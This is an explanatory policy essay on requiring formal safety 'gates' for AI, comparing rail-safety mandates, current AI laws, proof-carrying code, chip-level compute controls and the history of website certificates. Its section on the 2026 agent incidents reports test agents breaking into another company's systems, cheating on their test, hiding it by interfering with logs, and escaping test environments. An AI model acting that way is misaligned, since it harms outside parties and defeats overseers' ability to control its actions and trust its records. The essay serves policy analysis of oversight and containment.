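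The law gave railroads until the end of 2015. In 2012 the regulator relaxed some requirements, a change it expected to save between $620 million and $818 million over 20 years, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. In a separate report, GAO found that railroads would still struggle to meet the deadline. Congress then extended it to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had made enough progress. The railroads finished in December 2020, twelve years after the law passed and fifty years after investigators first raised the idea.

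By the time Congress was considering the bill, the four largest freight railroads had already settled on the same supplier's core technology. A mandate for AI gates in hospitals or offices would start with much less in place, and developers would release dozens of models during a twelve-year rollout. A rule requiring a new proof for each model would be much harder to phase in than one requiring a runtime check, because many of the approved models would be obsolete before every operator had complied.

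### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, told the September hearing that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the breach. They had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days hiding it, partly by trying to interfere with logs, Liu reports. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and attacked companies. By late August, no damage had been reported from any of the three developers' incidents, according to Claims Journal.

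In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters to OpenAI and Anthropic and called for hearings, Stanciuc reports in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). By mid-September, Senate negotiators were debating a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Either a proof certificate or ordinary test results could help a developer answer such a request.

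The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Large developers have a commercial reason to accept the blocking power in exchange for the override, since one federal rule is cheaper to follow than many state ones.

Other lawmakers preferred liability. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). In the House, Lori Trahan proposed making it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal also pressed for a vote on a bill that would have the Department of Energy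 test advanced AI.

None of these proposals includes a formal check on an agent's actions. A court may come closest to requiring one. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the breach, seeking an order that would bar the company and its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. If the group won, OpenAI would need a reliable way to stop its agents from gaining such access, and "no access without permission" is easier to turn into a specification than most safety rules. The gate would also have to run somewhere the agents could not reach, given what they tried to do to the logs.

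The White House took a softer line, announcing on 29 September that AI executives had signed a commitment to controls and audits, which President Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Most Republicans at the next day's hearing stressed competition with China. Senator Joni Ernst argued that China would not pause if the United States did, and the Democrat Gary Peters shared some of that worry. Fellow Democrat Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy.

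Chatsworth suggests that after a fatal incident, Congress could finish a mandate within weeks if members had already drafted and debated one. It would probably choose from the proposals that were ready, which in late 2026 were mainly about liability, testing, audits and the power to block a release. Supporters of gates would need a working system and a draft rule before the accident, because there would be little time to produce either afterwards.

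### How a mandate could spread between sectors

A requirement that worked in one sector would be easier to adopt in the next. Insurers and government buyers deal with many industries and could reuse the same contract terms. Suppliers that had paid to build a gate for banks would try to sell it to hospitals, and might lobby for a rule there too. Legislators could copy wording that had survived a court challenge.

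Rules about particular actions would probably spread more easily than rules about particular industries. "No payment without a recorded approval" means much the same in a bank, a hospital or a shop, and so does a ban on entering outside computer systems. A safe dose of medicine and a safe load on a power line have almost nothing in common, so each needs its own world model, specification and experts. Regulators would learn how to inspect certificates from a mandate for grid control, but most of the technical work for medicine would still have to be done.

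Legal boundaries would also limit how far a mandate spreads. The federal rule requiring positive train control excluded rapid transit, so it did not cover the New York subway or the Washington metro. It did cover PATH, a commuter line between New Jersey and Manhattan with no physical connection to the national rail network, because PATH had once belonged to that network and remained under the same regulator. The final rule also made exceptions for some passenger routes with little freight traffic and for some small railroads. If a mandate for one technology applied so unevenly to trains, a mandate for AI could easily stop after one or two industries.

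Cost-benefit rules would further slow the move to a legal requirement. An agency acting on its own authority usually has to show that a major rule's benefits justify its costs, which the railroad regulator tried and failed to do for years. A legislature can skip that step, but it would have to gather the votes again for each new sector, perhaps without a recent accident to build support.

### Resilience and sector rules

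Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument against general controls in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they find that safety concerns already slow adoption where mistakes are serious. In a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool that looked accurate in its developer's tests later missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

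Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society should become resilient enough to absorb failures and recover from them, and that existing regulators should deal with dangerous uses of AI as they appear. They give the example of the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading was thought to have contributed to a sudden fall in share prices. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too quickly. They also argue that drastic controls designed for superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

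This objection applies more to a universal mandate than to gates. A circuit breaker is a simple runtime check, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that society "can and must" regulate new high-risk uses. A gate for grid controllers would fit their approach quite well. They also worry that some existing rules for high-risk AI are too burdensome, which would count against a slow approval process for each certificate.

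The argument is weaker for AI that causes harm before anyone adopts it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risks arise mainly in deployment, but the Hugging Face breach happened during a test in OpenAI's development work, so no hospital regulator or bank supervisor had a chance to slow it down. Better defences at Hugging Face would have helped, which supports the case for resilience, but a gate around the test would have helped too. Resilience also does more than gates do against developers who ignore the law, which is partly why ARIA has moved towards it.

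### Regulators and buyers who resist

Regulators have practical reasons to hesitate before requiring a technology that few operators have used. A joint rail project in Illinois was meant to produce a standard train-control design, but the first system was not viable, and common standards took much longer than promised. An agency that had required that design would have forced railroads to buy equipment they later had to replace. A regulator that required AI gates could face the same problem, especially since the strongest measured results come from customer-service simulations.

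Mandatory gates would also need people to inspect them. Britain had more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in 2024, but independent firms made up a fairly small part of the market and faced numerous barriers, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Assurance covers many kinds of testing and review, and people who can judge a formal specification are scarcer still. A mandate introduced before there were enough of them would tempt regulators to accept certificates without much scrutiny.

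Some government buyers reject restrictions altogether. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

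The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The dispute was about terms of use, but the same reasoning could apply to a gate whose specification the supplier controls, because such a gate would let a company block a military action during an operation. The Pentagon might accept a gate if its own staff wrote the specification and could change it. DARPA's helicopter project also shows that the department values verified software for protecting vehicles from attackers. A general mandate would still probably need a military exemption. Developers that sold to the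 armed forces would then keep ungated versions of their most capable models, and regulators would have to prevent those versions from reaching other customers.

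## What the law requires now

No AI law in force in December 2026 appears to require a formal proof of safety, or to give a developer faster approval or lighter duties for supplying one. The laws rely on documents, tests, audits and incident reports. Most apply to a company, or to a model or product before release, and hardly any apply to each action an AI takes.

| Instrument | Applies to | Evidence of safety | Where the check falls | Penalty |
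|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Mainly providers of AI in listed fields, such as hiring and power supply | Risk management, test results and technical records, often assessed by the provider itself | Each system before sale | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (enforceable since August 2026) | Developers of large general models | Model evaluations, adversarial tests, risk assessments | The model | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and limits on sale |
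| White House accord (voluntary) | Six companies | Internal standards and an outside audit | The developer | None |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | The developer's own safety framework and reports | The developer and each new model | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same two thresholds | Much the same, plus registration | The developer and each new model | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
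| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Developers of superintelligent AI and its listed "precursors" | None, since it is a ban | The system's capabilities | Prohibition |
| China's generative AI rules (in force) | Providers of public services that could influence opinion | Security assessment using sample questions, and a filing | The service before launch, and users' messages | Warnings, suspension, fines under other laws |
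| United Kingdom (no frontier AI law) | Nobody | Voluntary government testing | The model, if its developer agrees | None |

### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, policing, medical devices and electricity supply. The provider, usually the company that sells the system, must manage the system's risks throughout its life, keep automatic logs, make human oversight possible, and make the system suitably accurate and robust. Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements.

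Some of the Act's requirements resemble a gatekeeper. Providers must test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance, much like a safety specification. The people overseeing a system must be able to halt it in a safe state, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. An engineer who built a grid controller on the black-box Simplex design could cite that design under both oversight and robustness.

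But the provider chooses the thresholds and can meet them with test results, which are a weak way to establish a very low probability. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one command in a million is dangerous, a provider needs n representative trials without a failure, where

(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

so n is about 3 million. A proof could support the same bound with far fewer trials, as long as the world model was right. Nothing in the Act obliges a regulator to accept the proof instead of the trials, so the provider might have to pay for both.

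In most of the listed fields, including electricity, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so the supplier of a gated grid controller would assess its own world model. Outside bodies mainly examine some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

Some grid software may fall outside the high-risk rules. AI for electricity supply is high-risk only if it is a "safety component", and an amending law narrowed that term in July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that AI used only to assist users or optimise performance doesn't automatically count if its failure creates no risk to health or safety. On this reading, a demand forecaster might not be covered, but a controller that can disconnect power lines probably would be.

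A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, a legal burden similar to repeating a static check. A runtime gate might reduce this burden, because a provider that replaced the neural network but kept the gate could argue that the system's compliance had not changed. The argument is untested, and it would be weaker for duties that concern the network itself, such as those on training data.

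The amending law also postponed the high-risk duties, most of which were due on 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. According to White & Case, the delay gives businesses time to understand technical standards and assessment procedures, many of which are still unfinished.

Those standards could determine whether a proof has any commercial value. They will set out how providers can comply (Data Protection Report, 2026), and a provider that follows an officially published standard is legally presumed to have met the duties that standard covers. If the robustness standard let a machine-checked proof replace some tests, as in aviation, proofs would start to save providers money.

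### Europe's powers over general-purpose models

Separate duties already apply to developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, try to provoke failures, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the market. According to White & Case, the July amendments also extended the office's supervision to some systems that developers build on their own models. This could bring more AI agents under its supervision.

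The Commission is reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that broke out of their tests. Proceedings could begin in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had asked both companies for information and was assessing their replies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had reported on the inquiries in October.

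The Act may not cover either company's incidents, because it exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Act doesn't apply, the EU's strongest powers don't cover the stage of development when these agents did their damage.

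An investigation could still lead to a gate without any new law. When the Commission has serious concerns about a systemic risk, a developer can offer commitments to reduce it, and the Commission can make them binding. OpenAI might commit to running its cybersecurity tests behind a gate that blocks every connection to an outside computer. But the Commission would probably also accept a well-isolated network without a formal proof, and that network would be cheaper to set up.

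### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed September's White House accord, which covers board oversight, controls and audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. At its launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

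The accord contained no dates at first. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the companies agreed to the following, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
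- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due. The companies write those standards themselves, so an auditor may be checking whether a company follows its own rules. A company could include a formal gate in those rules, and a competent auditor could then test whether the agents could bypass it, but the published commitments don't mention gates.

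It is also unclear whether the auditors are competent. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) calls this gap a giant loophole and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that required accreditation. The question is still fair, because an auditor who cannot read a formal specification would have to take the developer's word for what a proof covers.

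### California and New York

State laws are binding, but they leave the choice of safety measures to developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. They defend it as a way to gather evidence when premature rules might entrench ineffective policies.

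SB 53 can make a voluntary gate compulsory for a company that promises one. A large developer has to comply with its published framework, and the state can seek a penalty if it doesn't. If a framework stated that no agent could reach the internet without passing a formal check, giving an ungated agent internet access would break the law. The same provision gives developers a reason to keep such promises vague. A developer can also revise its framework if it publishes and explains the change.

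California's law also covers risks from a developer's internal use of its models, which European law may not cover. The developer must send summaries of its assessments of these risks to the state. If an agent escaped, the state could compare what happened with the summaries, though it would still depend on the developer's own account of the danger.

New York's RAISE Act uses similar definitions but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, and large developers must register with the state by then, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law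 Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) lists ways this could happen, including a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

Such a definition is too incomplete for a verifier to use as a specification. It gives a number of casualties but no acceptable probability, and no model of how an AI's actions might cause them. It also excludes most of the accidents for which gates are practical. A grid controller that injured ten people or a purchasing agent that paid a thousand false invoices would fall well below the threshold.

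The incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law. Insurers will have to get their data on losses elsewhere.

State fines are small. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts New York's maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that has the full set of duties, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% would be $15 million. A company with $50 billion in revenue would face the same $1 million maximum in New York but up to $1.5 billion in the EU. No state fine comes near the penalty needed in ARIA's game, which is about a fifth of the value of winning the race.

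Illinois has a similar law that starts in 2027. All three laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A company can comply with such a law without showing that its model is safe, as long as it reports honestly and does what it said it would.

### Proposals for stronger American laws

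California may soon require more. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended independent safety testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. He also recommended verified containment measures and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Verified containment is the proposal closest to a gate, because a formal check can establish that an agent has no permitted route to an outside network. But "verified" could equally mean that an inspector visited and approved the arrangements.

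The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill would apply to existing systems. By November, Casar was describing a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

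The bill would ban systems based on what they are capable of, so a proof of safe behaviour would not obviously help a developer whose system had a forbidden capability. Supporters of gates might want an exception for gated systems. Supporters of the ban could reply that a superintelligent system is the one most likely to find an error in the proof's world model.

### China's filing rules

Of these regimes, China's comes closest to requiring official approval before release. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this covers most public chatbots, and a provider can't launch one until the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, accepts the filing.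 The rules don't apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

The main evidence is a test on sample questions. The detailed method comes from TC260-003, a 2024 technical document that a national standard has since built on. The provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 questions and draws at least 1,000 for a test. The service passes if at least 90% of its answers are acceptable, so on a 1,000-question test it can pass with 100 unacceptable answers. Even a perfect score on that test would show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of answers to similar questions are unacceptable.

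The document also requires a model to refuse at least 95% of test questions on forbidden topics and no more than 5% of test questions it should answer. The American laws and the EU Act have no comparable requirement, although refusing harmless work is one of the main drawbacks of a gate. A regulator writing a rule for gates could similarly limit how many safe actions a gate may block.

Providers in China must also screen what users type, using keyword lists, classifiers or similar tools. Because the rules apply to individual exchanges, they are closer to a runtime check than Western laws are. But a keyword filter can show only that listed words are absent, and a classifier gives a statistical judgement. Many of the prohibited answers are political, such as calls to overthrow the state, so a service could pass every test and still be unsafe to connect to a power grid.

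### What a British committee wants

Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI, according to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it is not a regulator and depends on developers' cooperation. It can't require access to a model before release, or make a company act when it and the company disagree about the danger.

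The committee identified ten gaps, three of which are directly relevant to gates. Nobody has to verify a developer's safety claims independently, developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before release, and the government has no power to restrict or halt a deployment. The committee wants ministers to close all ten through targeted laws and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

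Proof certificates would suit independent verification, but how much access an outside inspector needs depends on the kind of gate. To confirm that a static proof applies to a particular neural network, the inspector needs the network itself, which the developer may refuse to hand over. For a runtime gate, the inspector mainly needs the gate's code, specification and world model.

The committee uses the phrase "safety-proof evidence" for evidence provided before release. The phrase doesn't appear to mean mathematical proof, and good test results would presumably count. A power to stop a system could supplement a gate but not replace it, because a regulator usually learns of a problem after something has gone wrong. The power would also be safer to use on a gated system with a tested backup.

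The first gap the committee lists is the lack of any definition of acceptable harm or risk thresholds. It says the government, accountable to Parliament, must make these decisions. Engineers building a gate can't write its specification until someone has decided what is acceptable, and at present they or their customers have to decide.

The report doesn't bind the government. In a September letter to the committee's chair, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said the government was still considering "the full range of potential interventions". It could still make gates mandatory or leave the law as it is.

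Independent verification would also have to rely on an immature profession. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology valued Britain's AI assurance market at about £1.01 billion in 2024 and thought it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down. According to its 2025 roadmap, written under the previous government, independent checking is weak because unsettled standards make it hard for customers to judge the quality of assurance firms, few people combine the necessary technical and legal skills, and developers often withhold information the checkers need. Formal certificates could ease the problems with judging quality and getting information, but they would worsen the skills shortage.

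### Rules that mention formal guarantees

The clearest official recognition of anything like a gatekeeper's guarantee is in a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers of general-purpose models can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its examples of safety measures include techniques that give high-assurance quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour. This is close to the definition of guaranteed safe AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose co-author Yoshua Bengio helped lead the drafting of the code.

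The same list includes filtering training data, teaching a model to refuse requests and monitoring its outputs. Signatories can choose whichever measures are appropriate. Since nobody can yet prove much about a large language model, signatories will presumably choose these measures over formal proof, which earns no extra credit under the code.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, a voluntary international standard from 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness, for example by proving that small changes to an input don't change the output much. Robustness is much narrower than safety, because a robust network could still give the same dangerous command for every similar input.

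Older rules for critical software may be more useful than the AI laws. A regulator that already accepts proofs about ordinary code, as aviation regulators do under DO-333, could give credit for a proof about a runtime gate even when nobody can prove anything about the AI behind it. The regulator would still have to decide whether the world model was accurate enough, and none of those laws sets a test for that.

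## How a mandate becomes a licence

A law that required gates would have to define which ones count. Otherwise a developer could present a valid proof about a world model that left out the danger. Some organization would therefore have to approve world models and specifications, and it could end up deciding who may operate. Browser makers gained that kind of power over website security certificates without any statute.

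### From a check to permission to operate

Suppose a country requires gates for AI that controls its power grid. The requirement could become a licence in four steps:

1. A regulator approves specifications. Suppliers can no longer choose their own limit on the probability of a blackout, and they may have to use a world model from an official list.
2. The regulator approves checkers. A certificate counts only if a listed program, or a listed firm running one, has validated it.
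3. Access comes to depend on a valid certificate. The grid operator connects only certified controllers, or cloud companies rent computing power only to certified customers.
4. Certificates expire, and the regulator can refuse to renew them or withdraw them early.

Each step has an ordinary safety reason. World models go out of date, for example, so a permanent certificate would eventually describe a grid that no longer existed. The third step changes a supplier's position most, because a product without a certificate can no longer run, whereas previously the supplier might have faced a fine or a lawsuit.

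Expiry is harder for an operator to evade than a shutdown order, because the operator can block the order but can't forge a renewal. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report that ARIA commissioned, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude that withholding a renewal is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely. They suggest chips that stop working unless the owner installs an approved update, perhaps every three months. A shorter period would let the authority stop a dangerous system sooner, but it would also leave honest operators less time to cope if the authority made a mistake or went offline.

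### Programs that carry their own proofs

Proof-carrying code is the oldest technical form of this idea. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) traces it to George Necula's 1998 thesis. The receiving computer publishes the rules a program must obey, and the programmer sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys them. The program starts only after a small checker on the receiving computer confirms that the proof is valid and concerns this exact program.

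The receiver doesn't have to trust the programmer, or even know who they are. If someone tampers with the program in transit, the checker rejects it unless the altered program still provably obeys the rules. Early uses covered simple properties such as type safety, which prevents errors like treating text as a memory address. Tegmark and Omohundro want much richer rules, because AI can now find proofs that people could not.

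None of this needs a central authority. A bank could publish rules for the purchasing agents it deals with and check each supplier's proof itself, and the suppliers could do the same to the bank. Dalrymple hoped that rival AI developers would check one another's certificates like this. But if a thousand companies each wrote their own rules, an agent that dealt with all of them would need a thousand proofs. Companies would save a lot of work by agreeing on one specification, so they could take step one for convenience before any regulator got involved.

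### Proving compliance without revealing the system

The receiver normally has to see a program to check a proof about it, and no developer wants to hand a rival a neural network that cost billions to train. A zero-knowledge proof can avoid this by convincing the receiver that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The usual illustration involves a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind friend who thinks they are identical. The friend hides the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Anyone who can see the colours always answers correctly. A bluffer is right only half the time, so their chance of getting 20 rounds right is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. The friend becomes convinced that the colours differ but never learns which ball is red.

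An AI developer could use the mathematical equivalent. It would publish a fingerprint of its network, h, which is a short number that in practice no other network shares. It would then prove in zero knowledge that it holds a network N and a proof certificate c for which

fingerprint(N) = h and check(N, W, S, c) = valid,

where W is the world model and S is the specification. A regulator would learn that the network with fingerprint h had passed, and nothing about how the network works. The regulator would still need to see W and S. If the developer could hide them too, it might prove its AI safe in an imaginary world where nothing ever goes wrong.

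Dalrymple wrote in 2024 that such proofs take substantial computing power, though the amount is declining. Two years later, Ammann still listed adapting them to certificates of this size as an unsolved problem. She also raised the more basic problem of giving outsiders good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in front of them. The fingerprint helps only if something trustworthy reports which network is running, and the chip is the most promising candidate.

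### Chips that check before they run

Tegmark and Omohundro propose processors that run only code with a valid proof, and a law requiring every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in this check. They compare this to drug approval in the United States, where a company has to satisfy government experts before it can sell a medicine. Here, though, the hardware would enforce the rule by refusing to run an unapproved program, rather than leaving regulators to fine the developer afterwards. Omohundro's *Regulating AGI* argues that very capable AI will defeat liability law, partly by hiding where it came from, and that provable rules should replace it.

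No such processor exists for advanced AI. Tegmark and Omohundro admitted in 2023 that some components of their plan had yet to be invented. They also expected that most programs able to pass would not be neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy to verify easily. They hope AI will work out what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Until then, a chip with this rule would block today's language models, so mandating it would come close to banning them.

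Existing chips check signatures rather than proofs. A modern phone, for example, starts only operating software that its maker has signed with a secret key. The signature shows only that whoever holds the key approved the program, whereas a proof, which anybody can write, shows that the program meets a specification. Today's hardware is therefore much better suited to enforcing licences than to checking proofs.

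Several proposals build on what chips can already do. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes chips that can verify their location, connect only to other chips on an approved list, or perform a fixed amount of computing before needing new permission. If each allowance is small, an authority can turn off a model by withholding the next one. Aguirre would start with a limit of 10²⁷ operations on the computing that goes into any model's output, and a speed limit of 10²⁰ operations per second. He writes that the relevant chips already have the features for a first version, and cites Apple's ability to lock stolen devices remotely.

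These controls measure computing use, which is only a rough guide to danger. Aguirre would combine them with an explicit licensing system. Developers of weaker AI would only have to notify the regulator, while developers of the most capable systems would have to supply quantitative guarantees of safety and control before they begin. A gatekeeper's certificate might provide such a guarantee.

Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could sign statements such as "training this model took less than a certain amount of computing" without revealing the exact figure. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), compares ways of fitting the design into existing data centres, from software changes to custom hardware.

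The idea came from Dalrymple, who originally wanted the chips to enforce agreed rules in complete privacy, so that no government would know where they were or what they were doing. The 2025 report, which he co-wrote, concludes that this is probably not feasible, at least at first. A search for security flaws involves the same computation whether the owner plans to fix them or exploit them, and nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a chip to check. Owners would have to share some information with an authority, which would then have to use its judgement.

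| Technical form | What it can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-carrying code | A program obeys a written rule | Works for ordinary software, but not for large neural networks |
| Certificates that developers check for one another | A rival's AI meets an agreed specification | Proposed |
| Zero-knowledge certificates | A hidden system has passed a check | The mathematics exists, but not at the scale gates need |
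| Signed reports from a chip | Which software the chip is running | In commercial use, with limits |
| Metered computing and remote permission | How much computing someone uses, and where | The parts exist, but the AI licensing scheme is a proposal |
| Chips that demand a proof | Every program meets a specification | Proposed |

### How browser makers came to license website certificates

A website certificate is a signed statement that a particular encryption key belongs to a particular site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and each browser comes with a list of the authorities it accepts. If a site's certificate comes from anyone else, the browser shows a full-page warning and most visitors leave. At first, sites used certificates mainly for payments and passwords. In July 2018, Google's Chrome began labelling every site without a certificate "not secure".

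An online shop could legally operate without a certificate, but few customers would type a card number into one without it. A handful of browser makers had taken all four steps. They set rules for certificates, chose who could issue them, warned users away from sites without one and removed issuers that broke the rules.

DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority, lost its place among trusted authorities within days. Intruders used its systems to issue a false certificate for Google on 10 July 2011, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. The certificate let an attacker impersonate Google and read what people sent to it. The security firm Fox-IT found that users at more than 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, had encountered it, and that one account with a weak password controlled all of DigiNotar's certificate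 servers (MIT Technology Review's *Fake Certificates Reveal Flaws in the Internet's Security*).

DigiNotar had discovered some of the false certificates in July and cancelled them without telling the browser makers. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, removed the company from its list on 30 August. Three days later, Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) explained that the removal was permanent, partly because DigiNotar had kept quiet for six weeks and nobody knew how far the breach went. US-CERT's *Fraudulent DigiNotar SSL Certificate* (2011) records that Microsoft removed DigiNotar from Windows too. Apple and Google also withdrew their trust. The Dutch government's online services, which relied on DigiNotar, were severely disrupted. A Dutch court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

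Symantec was much larger, with about 30% of the market. Google accused it of issuing 30,000 certificates without proper checks, while Symantec said only 127 were suspicious, according to Terms.Law's *Google Will Reject Symantec's SSL Certificates* (2017). After a long public debate, the Chrome team settled on a plan at the end of July 2017 to withdraw trust in stages. In August, Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a 30% stake in DigiCert. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out the withdrawal plan in September.

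Chrome began rejecting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the decision as a consensus among browser makers. Website owners who used the certificates had done nothing wrong, but they had to get new ones. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned that their sites would otherwise stop working in the major browsers.

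The browser makers gave Symantec about fifteen months and DigiNotar a few days. DigiNotar's breach was an emergency, but Symantec's size probably mattered as well, because banning it immediately would have broken a large part of the web. A regulator of AI gates could face the same problem. If one supplier's certificates covered a third of a country's hospitals, revoking them overnight might be more dangerous than leaving them in place.

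Browser makers also use expiry. Until March 2026, a website certificate could last up to 398 days. The maximum then fell to 200 days, and it will fall to 47 days in 2029. Site owners can manage the shorter limits because a program can renew certificates automatically. The non-profit Let's Encrypt has issued free certificates since 2015, so small sites didn't disappear when browser makers began to require certificates.

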